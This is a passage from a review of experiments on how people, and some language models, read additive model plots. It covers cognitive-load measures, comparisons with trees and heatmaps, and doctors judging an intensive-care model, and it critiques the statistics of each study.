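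Researchers also disagree about how many curves a reader can manage. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar argue that a large model stays understandable given enough time, because a reader can study each part separately and combine what they have learned. *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* (2026) assumes a tighter limit, since people can track only a few items at once. Its model of networks builds all interactions between features and motifs (patterns of links) from products of single-input functions, so 20 features and 10 motifs require 30 interaction functions instead of 200. Other models have far more terms. In the benchmark in *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects*, the neural GA2M NODE-GA2M averaged 98 pairwise terms per classification dataset and 89 per regression dataset, besides its single-input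 curves.

These arguments about readers come from people who design models. A few experiments have measured *cognitive load*, the mental effort that a task demands, for models with different numbers of terms and bends. They used reading time, memory and people's own ratings, which do not always agree.

### Counting chunks

In *COGAM*, Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020) wanted to measure the mental effort a whole display requires, so that software could keep it low. Earlier research on line graphs had found that people take longer to understand a graph when its trend changes more often, especially when it reverses. The team therefore divided each curve into *visual chunks* at its turning points, where it switches between rising and falling. A curve with three turning points has four chunks.

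Their displays could show a straight-line relationship either as a line graph or as a "lollipop", a dot on a stick whose distance from the axis gives the slope. The load formula is

load ∝ C + α·L + β·B

where C is the total number of chunks in all the curved graphs, L is the number of straight-line graphs and B is the number of lollipops. The weights α and β express how much load a straight line or a lollipop adds compared with one chunk. Inputs that the display leaves out add nothing.

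To estimate the weights, they made 27 displays of models that predict house prices. The displays had 4, 8 or 12 inputs, and between none and all of the relationships were curved. Each participant studied one display, knowing that it would disappear before the questions began, and the software recorded how long they took. The measure therefore includes the time people spent memorising. Of 1,318 people who started, 305 passed a test of graph reading and took part. The fitted equation was

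log(time) = 0.385·(curved graphs) − 0.073·(chunks) + 0.071·(straight-line graphs) + 0.049·(lollipops) + other terms

The other terms are a constant and adjustments for age and accuracy of recall. The equation explained 34% of the variance, so most of the differences in reading time had other causes.

If the logarithm is natural, each extra straight-line graph increased reading time by about 7% and each lollipop by about 5%. Curved graphs had 3.4 chunks on average, which gives a net coefficient of about 0.14, or 15% more time per graph. By this estimate, studying twelve such curves would take about three times as long as studying four.

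Taken literally, the negative coefficient for chunks means that people spent less time on a display when its curves had more bends and the number of curves stayed the same. This is probably because the number of chunks per curve hardly varied in this study, so displays with more curves also had more chunks and the data could not separate the two effects. Concurvity causes the same problem in GAMs. To avoid it, Abdul and colleagues substituted 0.293 times the number of chunks for the number of curved graphs. This gives a positive coefficient of 0.039 per chunk, which combines the added time for another curve with that for another bend. They suggest that readers process several chunks as a batch. The calibration is good evidence that more graphs take longer to study, but it does not show that more bends do.

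The weights they derived from it, α = 1.83 and β = 0.686, need some care. A straight line counts as 1.83 chunks, while a gentle curve without turning points counts as one, so straightening a curve can raise the calculated load. The value of β also does not match its definition, which is a lollipop's coefficient divided by a chunk's. That ratio is about 1.2, while 0.686 is roughly a lollipop's coefficient divided by that of a straight-line graph. For a display with three curves of four chunks each and nine lollipops, the load is 18 with the printed value and 23 with 1.2. A display with twelve such curves has a load of 48, so the first display ranks as simpler with either value.

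### Remembering a model and using it

The COGAM method produces these mixed displays by dropping the inputs that predict the outcome least well, straightening the relationships that are already closest to straight, and fitting smooth curves for the rest. Trying many combinations gives a range of models. On two of four datasets, some of them matched the accuracy of a full GAM with about the same cognitive load as a sparse linear model, which keeps only the most important inputs.

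For the main experiment, Abdul and colleagues picked a hybrid that had this advantage on the Boston house-price data. They compared it with a sparse linear model, drawn as lollipops, and a full GAM, drawn as a grid of curves. Each participant studied one of the three, then redrew or reset four of its relationships from memory and matched unlabelled shapes to input names. They then saw the display again and answered questions about how much the price would change if one input moved from one value to another.

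| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Time spent studying the display | Longest for the full GAM, no significant difference between the other two |
| Relationships reproduced from memory | Least accurate for the full GAM, no significant difference between the other two |
| Self-rated mental effort | No significant difference (average 5.8 out of 7) |
| Shapes matched to inputs | No significant difference (average 3.2 out of 4) |
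| "What if this input changed?" | Most accurate for the full GAM, then the hybrid, then the linear model |

The GAM was the hardest model to memorize but the easiest to use when it was back on the screen. One participant recalled that some of its factors "didn't seem much different from random noise". To answer a what-if question from a curve, though, readers only have to find two heights and subtract, because of the difference property. With a lollipop, they have to multiply a slope by the change in the input, and several participants complained about that arithmetic or about negative multipliers.

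The experiment therefore compared two kinds of drawing as well as two kinds of model. People shown a linear model as straight-line graphs might have answered the what-if questions as well as those shown the GAM, but the experiment had no such group. The memory result has a similar weakness, since redrawing a wavy line is harder than setting a slider to the right slope. Readers who can keep the plots at hand also don't need to memorise them, so poor recall matters more for people who have to judge cases away from the screen.

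According to the report, 398 of 1,858 entrants passed the graph-reading test, but the three groups of 130, 131 and 120 people total only 381. The report does not account for the other 17, though a gap this small is unlikely to affect the main results.

The second discrepancy matters more because it concerns which model people found easiest to understand. According to the statistical test, participants rated the linear model and the hybrid as easier than the GAM. But the text calls the linear model "surprisingly hard to understand compared to GAMs", and later describes it as the least easy of the three, both subjectively and objectively. The test result is more consistent with the paper's other statement that people found the hybrid as easy as the linear model. The text may have confused people's ratings with their answers to the what-if questions, on which the linear model did come last.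 Until this is resolved, the ratings can't be used as evidence that either the linear model or the GAM is easier to understand.

### Rated effort and the number of bends

The calibration could not isolate the effect of bends. Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, studied bends directly by showing people single curves. They fitted three kinds of GAM to 20 real datasets and, from the resulting 1,120 plots, selected 144 that varied in shape. They standardised the axes and removed all information about what the curves represented. Fifty-seven participants rated plots for mental effort on a nine-point scale, ranked others, and chose the more demanding plot in each of several pairs.

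The researchers then tried to predict each plot's average rating from one measurable property at a time. The best was the number of "kinks", by which they mean local maxima and minima, the turning points of the curve. It explained 86.4% of the variance in this formula:

predicted effort = 1.724 + 1.377·ln(1 + number of turning points)

| Turning points | Predicted effort, from 1 to 9 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 |
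| 1 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 3.9 |
| 6 | 4.4 |
| 12 | 5.3 |
| 50 | 7.1 |

Because of the logarithm, the first few bends add the most. The first turning point adds about one point, while the twelfth adds about a tenth of a point. In the paper's example, the curve for a single input has 6, 4 and 50 turning points in three GAMs. Kruschel and colleagues would choose between the first two on accuracy and suspect the third is too complex to work with.

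A figure of 86.4% is very high for a prediction of people's opinions, partly because of the study's design. The logarithmic transformation raised it from 73.2%. Averaging also raised it, because at least 12 people rated each plot and their individual differences largely cancelled out. Suppose that half of the variance in single ratings comes from real differences between plots and half from the quirks of individual raters. A property that captured the differences between plots perfectly would explain only 50% of the variance in single ratings, but 92% of the variance in averages of twelve.

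Without context, the raters also had little to judge except the shape of the line. A doctor who expects risk to rise at both ends of the blood-pressure scale may find a U-shaped curve easy, but may need to think about a straight line that contradicts experience. Perceived complexity is harder to predict when the material is more varied. *Eye of the Beholder* (2025) tried to predict how complex people find visualisations in general, and its best regression, which used all the measured features, reached only 49%.

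The pairwise choices give a better idea of how well the formula predicts individuals. Its predictions matched the participant's choice in 75.4% of cases and contradicted it in 15.6%. In the remaining 9.0%, it gave no prediction because both plots had the same number of turning points. The average ratings matched only 80.3% of the choices and contradicted 17.5%. So the formula predicts choices nearly as well as a group's average ratings do, but any one reader may still find the "simpler" plot harder.

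Kruschel and colleagues conclude that turning points may be a better measure than the visual chunks used in COGAM, but the evidence is weak. With the logarithm, chunks explained 85.7% of the variance, almost the same as turning points. For a smooth curve, the number of chunks is the number of turning points plus one, so the small differences must come from how the software counts in less clear cases, such as curves with flat stretches. Both counts also leave out some features a reader would notice. For example, a curve that rises in twenty uneven steps and never falls has no turning points, so the formula assigns it the same effort as a straight line.

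Effort is also different from error. Kruschel and colleagues mention a preliminary analysis in which plots with higher predicted effort led more participants to misread values, which suggests that the two are related for this basic task. Doctors have also complained about fluctuating curves. But in COGAM's main experiment, the model that took longest to study also led to the most accurate answers, and self-rated effort did not differ between models even though reading times did. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), which tested several methods for explaining models, similarly found that people's ratings of an explanation's quality did not predict how much it helped them work out what the model would do in a changed case.

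The difference matters if developers use predicted effort to guide model building, as Kruschel and colleagues suggest. A straight line is the easiest curve to read, but replacing a real bend with one makes the model wrong. Smoothing penalties carry the same risk.

### More terms when every curve is a straight line

Ordinary linear regression is a GAM whose curves are all straight lines, so researchers can use it to study the effect of the number of terms without any bends. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated the selling prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a linear model.

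The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Some saw a model with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others a model with eight. For half of each group the coefficients were visible, and for the other half the model was a black box. A fifth group had no model. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, and the researchers had built the two models and chosen the apartments so that the predictions on typical apartments were identical after rounding. Any difference between the groups therefore came from the presentation. The model with two inputs was

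price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

After ten practice apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict for each new one, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. These are the average results for ten typical apartments, from the version of the study published in 2021:

| Model shown | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Distance between own estimate and the model's | Error in own estimate |
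|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, coefficients visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight inputs, coefficients visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two inputs, black box | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight inputs, black box | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | | | $331,000 |

Seeing the coefficients helped people predict the model's output when there were two. With eight, their error was almost twice as large, and larger than for people who saw no coefficients. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, gave the same pattern.

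Overlapping inputs may be part of the reason. The larger model had a negative coefficient for the total number of rooms, to compensate for the coefficients of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that readers may have found this confusing or taken it for a mistake.

This result seems to conflict with COGAM, where participants answered best with the model that had the most curves, but the tasks were different. A what-if question about one input requires only one curve, whereas predicting the total requires every term. In an additive model, extra terms should therefore make the second task harder but not the first, though no experiment here has tested this directly. Participants in the apartment study also had to multiply coefficients by values, which readers of a curve don't have to do, so six more terms could add less effort with plots.

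Understanding the model better did not lead to better estimates. People who saw the two-input model with its coefficients followed it no more closely than people who saw the eight-input black box, although in the first experiment they said they were slightly more confident in it. Every group would have done better by copying the model, whose average error on these ten apartments was below $180,000. Having any model reduced people's errors by about $90,000, far more than any change in how the model was presented did.

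### Noticing the model's mistakes

The most surprising result concerned apartments that the model overpriced. The researchers invented one to exploit the model's large coefficient for bathrooms. It has one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, and the two-input model values it at $1,516,000. An invented apartment has no true price, but the researchers were confident that the prediction was much too high.

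Participants who saw the coefficients stayed closer to the model's price than those who saw a black box, although the researchers had expected visible coefficients to help people spot the problem. The second experiment confirmed this result. The four groups' averages in the first experiment ranged from $1.25 million to $1.48 million. For a less extreme apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, neither experiment found a clear effect of transparency on how far people departed from the model.

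In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they knew there would be a model, then revised their estimates after seeing its predictions. This time, showing the coefficients made no significant difference to how well people corrected the model's mistakes. People may notice an odd apartment more easily when they look at it before any coefficients distract them. Alternatively, people in the earlier experiments who could work out the model's prediction may have anchored on their own calculation, which was too high because the model's prediction was too high.

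The fourth experiment separated these explanations. It dropped the step in which people guessed the model's prediction, and it warned half of its 800 participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw coefficients again stayed closer to the excessive prices when there was no warning, but the difference was no longer significant when there was one. Anchoring on their own calculations cannot explain this result, because participants did not calculate a prediction themselves.

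Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the effect to information overload, but distraction fits the finding better than the quantity of information does. Working through the model's arithmetic takes attention away from the apartment. Everyone in the fourth experiment saw a two-input model, so two coefficients and a constant were enough to produce the effect. In the first experiment, the number of inputs did not significantly affect how far people departed from the model's price for the three-bathroom apartment. If distraction is the cause, even a GAM with a few simple curves could have the same effect, although these experiments showed coefficients and not plots.

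The researchers could see from the coefficients that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they designed the test apartments around this weakness. They say this would have been harder with a black box. They were examining the model as a whole, while the participants were pricing one apartment after another. Visible structure can therefore help someone check a model before use and still hinder someone who uses it case by case. For people who use a model case by case, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest warning them about unusual cases, asking for their own estimate first, and hiding the model's details until they ask for them.

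### Readers who passed the test

The two studies of curves excluded many people before they saw a single GAM plot.

| Study | Requirement | Passed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| COGAM, calibration | At least 80% on a test with line and lollipop charts | 305 of 1,318 | 23% |
| COGAM, main experiment | The same | 398 of 1,858 | 21% |
| Kruschel and colleagues | All five questions about line graphs correct | 57 of 83 | 69% |

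Such a filter is reasonable because people who cannot read a line graph add noise to a study of which line graphs are harder, and paid online participants sometimes click through without trying. But the results then describe people who were already good with graphs. The full GAM's advantage on what-if questions depends on reading two heights accurately from a curve, the kind of skill the test selected for. That advantage could shrink or disappear among the nearly four in five entrants who failed.

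Abdul and colleagues infer from their low pass rate that most lay people are not qualified enough to interpret such explanations effectively. That may be too pessimistic, because the pass rate depends heavily on the test. Their test included comparisons across several charts and questions about changing several inputs at once. Kruschel and colleagues asked five questions about line graphs only, and more than two thirds of their recruits answered all five correctly.

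The apartment study did not test whether participants could read graphs. It required them only to live in the United States, have a good record on the recruitment platform and answer one question about how many inputs the model used. Its results therefore cover a wider range of lay readers, but they concern a list of coefficients. None of these experiments asked people to read a heatmap. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar consider heatmaps harder to understand than curves, and the COGAM formula has no term for them.

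## Experiments comparing additive plots with other displays and aids

The experiments on readers' effort mostly compared one additive model with another. An analyst can also choose a different kind of display, such as a decision tree, a list of rules or a heatmap, or add an aid such as a written guide or a chatbot. Three experiments, all using data on bike rentals, tested these alternatives and marked people's answers right or wrong. Researchers have also asked language models similar questions, giving them the curves as text.

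### Curves against trees, rules and equations

Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, trained several simpler models to imitate a neural network that predicts demand for rental bikes. They then asked 50 people questions about the results. Participants saw these approximations rather than the neural network itself, but one of them was a tree-based GAM with one plot per input, which takes the same skill to read as any other GAM.

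The participants were doctoral students in science and engineering, or college-educated people who had taken a course in machine learning. The paper calls them practitioners, which overstates their experience. Each person used a single display. The first 24 people got either a GAM with five inputs or a tree four levels deep. The next 14 got a smaller GAM or a smaller tree, and the last 12 got either a linear equation or a set of five rules. People were randomly assigned to displays within each of these three stages, so the fairest comparisons are between the two displays in the same stage.

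| | GAM, 5 inputs | Tree, 4 levels | GAM, 2 inputs | Tree, 2 levels | Linear, 2 inputs | Five rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12 | 12 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Ranked the top two inputs correctly | 75% | 58% | 100% | 86% | 83% | 0% |
| Described the daily peaks in demand | 75% | 0% | 57% | 0% | 0% | 67% |
| Computed a change in the prediction | 33% | 25% | 14% | 100% | 83% | 0% |
| Found an error in the data | 33% | 8% | | | | 0% |
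| Average time in minutes | 11.7 | 17.5 | 7.2 | 6.2 | 5.2 | 14.9 |

The clearest result was for the hour of day, where nine of the twelve people with the larger GAM described peaks in the morning and late afternoon, and none of the twelve with the larger tree did. If the two displays revealed the peaks equally well, a gap this large would occur in only about one in 3,000 such experiments. Seven of the tree readers described a single hump, and the other five described a steady rise. This may be partly because the tree had only four levels, which give at most 16 end points to cover all five inputs.

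The other differences between these two groups are less certain. The data contained an error that made demand look lower in spring than in winter. Four GAM readers and one tree reader found it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 45% of the GAM readers and none of the tree readers ranked all five inputs correctly, which a random guess would achieve once in 120 attempts. But the groups were closer on a measure that gives partial credit, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The GAM readers scored 0.94 and the tree readers 0.89. The tree readers' most common mistake was to swap the two least important inputs.

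Readers of the GAM plots did surprisingly badly on a question that should suit such plots. They were asked how predicted demand changes at 11 o'clock when the temperature rises from 15 to 20. By the difference property, the temperature curve alone gives the answer. Only four of the twelve readers of the larger GAM and one of the seven readers of the smaller one got it right, compared with all seven readers of the small tree. This is probably because trees and equations print their numbers, whereas GAM readers have to estimate heights by eye. Curves did better on such questions in the COGAM experiment, but its participants had all passed a graph-reading test.

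The linear equation was the quickest display to use, and five of its six readers computed the change correctly. However, all six described demand for bike rentals as rising with the hour. That description fits the equation but not the actual rentals, because a straight line cannot show rush hours.

The displays also differed in how accurately they predicted demand. The larger GAM had a typical error (root mean square) of 1.07, compared with 1.16 for the larger tree and 1.54 for the linear equation. Bigger trees can be more accurate because they can represent interactions. In a separate comparison, Tan and colleagues report an error of 0.60 for a decision tree and 0.98 for a GAM with all the inputs. But even a six-level tree, which only roughly matched that GAM, had 64 end points and was hard to read on a page. The experiment supports using additive plots rather than trees of a printable size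 for seeing patterns, and small trees for looking up a number. It doesn't show how well people would cope with a tree that matches the network more closely than the GAM does.

Tan designed and ran the experiment, and the additive explanations came from a method that the team was proposing.

### Conditional curves against heatmaps

*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* reports an online study in which people had to read pairwise terms, which Tan and colleagues did not test. The 25 unpaid participants, who ranged from novices to experts in machine learning, answered multiple-choice questions about how the hour affects predicted bike rentals. Everyone used both CALM, which gives an input different curves under different conditions, and a GA2M's curve and heatmaps. They answered 54% of the questions correctly with CALM and 34% with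 the GA2M, a statistically significant difference.

These percentages depend on very few questions. One question asked how long the hour takes to lower the prediction by 50 rentals, and 40% of people got it right with CALM and 12% with the GA2M. On the other question, the figures were 68% and 56%. The averages of these figures are exactly 54% and 34%, so the comparison comes from two questions per display. Thirteen participants rated themselves advanced or expert, and they scored 65.4% with CALM and 30.8% with the GA2M. It is possible to work out from these percentages how many answers each group got right:

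| Participants | Answers per display | Right with CALM | Right with the GA2M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 advanced or expert | 26 | 17 | 8 |
| 12 others | 24 | 10 | 9 |
| All 25 | 50 | 27 | 17 |

The paper says that CALM's advantage holds even among advanced and expert readers, for whom heatmaps are standard tools. In fact, these readers account for nearly all of the advantage. The other twelve people gave only one more right answer with CALM than with the GA2M. The difference between the groups may be due to chance, since there were so few answers, but the results give little reason to think that conditional curves help beginners.

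Heatmap scores did not rise with expertise. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.29), though a sample of 25 can easily produce such a value without any real relationship. The paper does not state the chance level, but if each question had four options, guessing would give about six right answers from 25 people. Only three people answered the 50-rental question correctly with heatmaps, so the others may have been making the same mistake rather than guessing.

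CALM's inventors ran the study, and parts of the design favoured their model. Participants always used CALM first, after reading instructions for its plots and answering five warm-up questions about an artificial model, on which they scored 83%. They had no such warm-up for the GA2M and may have been tired by the time they reached it, though having already worked with the bike data could have helped them. The paper acknowledges that it did not balance the order. The questions were also about changes in a single input, which CALM is designed to make easy to read.

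Participants also rated CALM as easier to use and felt more confident with it. The study gives some direct support to the common assumption that heatmaps are hard to read. But no participants used a plain GAM, so the study can't show how much harder heatmaps are to read than ordinary curves.

### Outperforming a weakened model

Experiments can also test whether readers can correct a model's mistakes. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) deliberately weakened an EBM by training it on only a small part of the bike data. This raised its average error from about 80 rentals an hour to about 130 and made some of its curves implausible, such as one that predicted more demand at high wind speeds.

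The 42 participants, recruited online, had at least a year of work experience and jobs that involved making decisions. All saw the model's predictions and plots. One group could also question a chatbot with access to the model, while the other could consult written questions and answers about reading the plots. Both groups knew the model was imperfect.

Participants first practised on 16 cases, half of which the model predicted well and half badly, and got feedback on their own errors and the model's. Then they made predictions for new cases without feedback or assistance, for a bonus of up to £8. Finally, they answered eight questions about how the model behaves and eight about where it is weak. For each question about weaknesses, they had to pick the range of an input where the model differed most from one trained on all the data.

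| | Chatbot | Written guidance | Everyone | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in rentals | 100.7 | 97.9 | 99.3 | 120.6 (the model) |
| Questions about the model | 50% | 47% | 48% | 20% (guessing) |
| Weak regions located | 34% | 31% | 33% | 17% (guessing) |

The chatbot made no significant difference to any of these measures. Judging from the reported test statistics, however, it could have raised scores on the questions about the model by about 15 percentage points or lowered them by about 9. Kruschel and colleagues therefore seem too confident in expecting that a much larger sample would not change the result. Their reason is that the observed differences are so small. Participants also made only modest use of the chatbot, so the experiment tests the effect of offering a chatbot better than the effect of using one.

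People's predictions were 18% more accurate than the model's, even though they did not know the model well. Assuming they guessed at random when they did not know an answer, they knew about 35% of the answers to questions about the model's behaviour and 20% of those about its weak regions.

General knowledge about bicycles could explain much of the gain in prediction. Anyone who knows that people avoid cycling in strong wind doesn't need a plot to correct a model that predicts the opposite. Participants may not have needed to know which predictions were wrong. Averaging two independent, equally accurate estimates typically reduces the error by about 29%, so participants could have achieved an 18% gain just by moving each prediction partway towards a sensible guess of their own. The practice cases taught them about typical demand as well as the model.

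General knowledge explains the scores on the other questions less easily, because Kruschel and colleagues took the right answers from the weakened model's actual behaviour, which doesn't always follow common sense. Scores above chance therefore suggest that people learned something from the plots, although common sense still gives the right answer wherever the model follows it. The researchers acknowledge that their design cannot separate knowledge of the model from intuition about bikes or simple rules learned in practice. Adding a group that sees the predictions without the plots would be the most direct test. The researchers plan a larger study that varies the plots, the assistance and the feedback separately.

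In the apartment experiments of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people would have done better by copying the model. This study, by contrast, deliberately used a poor model, and participants had practised on cases chosen to expose its errors. The result shows that lay readers can improve on a bad EBM in a familiar domain, but it is little evidence of how they would do with a good model or in a subject where they have no intuitions to draw on.

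### Reading too much into a clear display

Readers who score badly do less harm if they know they are unsure, but Xuan, Small and colleagues found in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* that people are often confident in wrong conclusions. Their 200 online participants saw four kinds of explanation of a logistic regression or a decision tree: the model's architecture, a picture of its decision surface, a ranking of its inputs by importance, and a counterfactual, which gives the smallest change that would alter the decision. For each kind, they judged one statement about something the explanation showed and one about something it left open.

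People understood the importance ranking and the decision surface best, but they also drew unsupported conclusions from them most often. People who drew such conclusions were more confident than those who recognised the limits of the explanation. The model's architecture was harder to understand but less misleading.

Xuan and colleagues did not test GAM plots. If their finding applies to them, the clarity of a GAM's curves could encourage mistakes such as treating a curve for blood pressure as the effect of a drug that lowers blood pressure. An experiment to test this would have to include questions that readers cannot answer from the plots, and give credit to readers who notice this.

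### Language models as readers

An EBM's curves are lookup tables, so a language model can read them as text without losing anything. Because an EBM is additive, software can also show the language model one curve at a time and then combine the summaries. In *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs* (2023), Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues applied this method to a model that predicts deaths from pneumonia. They told GPT-4 to watch for abnormal patterns and then asked it for a ranked list of surprises. Its answer included a drop in predicted risk when creatinine, a marker of poor kidney function, rose above about 5, and impossible negative values for albumin, a blood protein.

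These examples are impressive, but the paper did not score them or report how many anomalies GPT-4 missed or how many of its listed surprises were false alarms. One item on the list was that risk falls as blood pressure rises, which should not surprise a doctor, because low blood pressure is a known danger sign in severe infections. Lengerich and colleagues point out that another item, about albumin, could refer to any of three parts of the curve. They call their results preliminary and warn that GPT-4 may have seen published papers about models of the same data, though not the data themselves.

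The researchers, who develop additive models themselves, accept one wrong answer from GPT-4 as correct. They asked it for the average risk of an 82-year-old patient. GPT-4 found the right height on the age curve, 0.29, and converted it into a probability of 57.2%. But 0.29 is only the contribution of age, and the score also includes the model's constant. With a constant of −2.5, as in the invented hospital model, a contribution of 0.29 raises the risk from 7.6% to 9.9%.

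Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024), in *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, added tests with right and wrong answers, using 31 curves from EBMs trained on six datasets:

| Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Read the height at a given point | 3 of 75 | 64 of 75 |
| Recognise a curve that only rises or only falls | 2 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Find the largest jump | 9 of 31 | 27 of 31 |

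Guessing would rarely give the right height. The middle row is less impressive than it looks, because GPT-4 also wrongly said that 9 of the other 50 curves only rise or only fall, although most of these nearly do. Overall, it classified 52 of 62 curves correctly, while always answering "neither" would have got 50 right.

Bordt and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4 was reading the curves or repeating information from its training. They took a model of survival on the Titanic and swapped its values for men and women. GPT-4 then reported that being male raised the chance of survival and called this counterintuitive. Its description of a model of iris flowers also changed when they turned the curves upside down. They describe this evidence as far from conclusive.

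No people took these tests, so the scores cannot show whether GPT-4 reads curves better than a person does. They also do not show what current language models can do, because GPT-4 did far better than GPT-3.5 and current models are far more capable than GPT-4.

Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-imodels*, turned such tests into a measure of interpretability. They gave GPT-4o the printed text of a trained model and asked questions with known answers, such as what the model predicts for a given case, which input matters most, or which value of an input would produce a given prediction. They wrote 200 tests and held out 157 for the final evaluation. GPT-4o passed 69% of the final tests when given ordinary linear regression, the highest score they report for an existing method. It passed 17% when given TabPFN, an accurate black box, which roughly indicates how many tests a reader can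 pass with little information about how a model works.

They then used coding agents (language models that write and run programs) to repeatedly redesign the models and their printouts to improve both accuracy and test scores. One of the resulting models, HingeEBM, passed 71% of the tests and predicted nearly as well as TabPFN. Other agents that used the new models for data analysis scored 8% to 73% higher than with standard tools. GPT-4o graded those analyses by comparing them with human experts' work.

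A printout can contain everything a reader needs and still be hard to use. In one example, GPT-4o could predict the output of a linear model from its equation, but could not work backwards from a desired output to the input that would produce it, even though the equation was structurally transparent. Singh and colleagues designed their tests as a substitute for experiments with people, because they want models that agents can interpret. A high score therefore shows that GPT-4o can use a particular printout, but not whether a person could.

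## Doctors and data scientists reading additive models in realistic tasks

Before a hospital uses a GAM, doctors can review its plots and remove any that look wrong. Hegselmann and colleagues tried out such a review in 2020 with a model that predicts death in hospital from the first 48 hours of an intensive-care stay. The model had 68 plots (34 curves and 34 heatmaps), and twelve doctors at University Hospital Münster in Germany each judged the same eight. At about the same time, two other teams watched professional data scientists work with GAM plots. All three studies are early and small. Researchers have since followed up the work on data scientists, but the Münster study appears to have no direct replication.

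### Twelve doctors, eight functions

The doctors had no previous experience with GAMs and learned about them from a ten-minute video. Four had a scientific background, four were medical specialists and four were residents, who are still in specialist training. One machine-learning researcher and two doctors had chosen four curves and four heatmaps together. They judged that two of each contradicted medical knowledge.

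For each function, the doctors read off the risk at a given value and found a value with a given risk. They answered yes or no to three to five statements, such as that risk rises once the breathing rate passes 15 breaths a minute. Finally, they decided whether to keep the function in the model and rated how certain they were that they understood it.

| | Scientific background | Specialists | Residents | All |
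|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values read correctly | 89% | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Statements judged correctly | 82% | 89% | 78% | 83% |
| Agreement on what to keep (alpha) | 0.21 | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.01 |

Most errors in reading values were small, such as giving the height of the neighbouring step. The statements were a better test, but guessing would get half of them right. If the doctors guessed whenever they did not know, their score of 83% means they knew about two thirds of the answers. The paper's margin of two percentage points is calculated as if the 360 answers were independent, but they came from only twelve people, so the real uncertainty is larger.

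The doctors' median rating of their own understanding was "certain", the second-highest of seven levels. Hegselmann and colleagues conclude that doctors can interpret these functions but warn that they may overestimate how well they understand them. The ratings partly tracked accuracy, since residents were both the least accurate and the least certain. But doctors with a scientific background were more certain than the specialists, even though the specialists scored higher.

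Heatmaps caused no more errors than curves did, which is surprising given how badly people did with heatmaps in the bike-rental study. But the doctors looked at one heatmap at a time and never had to combine several. They also saw the curves first, so they had more practice by the time they reached the heatmaps.

Some misunderstandings would not have shown up in the scores. For one question, doctors had to find a value with a risk of 0.150 in base-10 log-odds, which they could do by matching a number on the axis. For a patient at the model's base risk, a contribution of 0.150 raises the probability of death from 7.7% to about 10.6%, but no question required this conversion.

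Some statements about heatmaps could have encouraged a mistake. One was that patients with high blood pressure and normal motor responses have an above-average probability of dying. A heatmap alone doesn't show whether this is true, because blood pressure and motor response also contribute to the prediction through their own curves. A doctor could read the colours correctly and have the answer marked as correct, but still be wrong about the risk the model predicts for such patients.

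### Agreement no better than chance

The doctors' decisions about which functions to keep hardly agreed at all. Hegselmann and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For example, if doctors keep half of all functions, two decisions picked at random differ 50% of the time. If two doctors who look at the same function differ only 10% of the time, alpha is 1 − 10/50 = 0.8. The doctors' actual alpha was 0.01, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.10.

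For comparison, *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.71 for ten clinicians in a pilot study. But they were rating ways to explain a prediction, which is easier to agree on than what a model should contain.

An alpha near zero means that knowing which function a doctor was looking at barely helps predict whether the doctor kept it. Alpha does not measure how often the doctors disagreed. If they had kept 90% of the functions, two doctors could agree 82% of the time even with an alpha of zero. The paper does not report what share they kept.

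Hegselmann and colleagues argue that the doctors disagreed because they applied different standards, not because they misunderstood the plots. Some kept many functions and would have treated the model's output with caution, while others kept only functions that matched their medical knowledge. The researchers had expected low agreement because the question left so much room for interpretation. A doctor might reasonably keep an odd-looking curve because it helps the model predict, or reject it because nobody can explain it.

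A rough calculation helps to compare these explanations. It assumes that the doctors keep about half of the functions overall.

| How invented doctors decide | Approximate alpha |
|---|---|
| They share one standard, but each decision depends on a reading that is right 83% of the time | 0.44 |
| They rank the functions identically, but each is equally likely to keep any number from none to all eight | 0.25 |
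| They keep 70% of the functions that fit medical knowledge and 30% of the others | 0.16 |

All three values lie above the study's interval. Misreading at the rate seen in the statements would therefore have left the doctors in much closer agreement than they were, which supports the researchers' view. Differences in strictness can't fully explain the disagreement either, unless most doctors kept nearly all the functions or almost none. The doctors probably also disagreed about which functions were implausible. The team that prepared the study had also found it hard to decide whether a function contradicted medical knowledge.

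Clinicians and developers can also look for different things in the same display. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) describes a study of 112 clinicians and developers in which the developers emphasised interpretability and the clinicians wanted clinical plausibility. The Münster result suggests that clinicians also disagree with each other about what is plausible.

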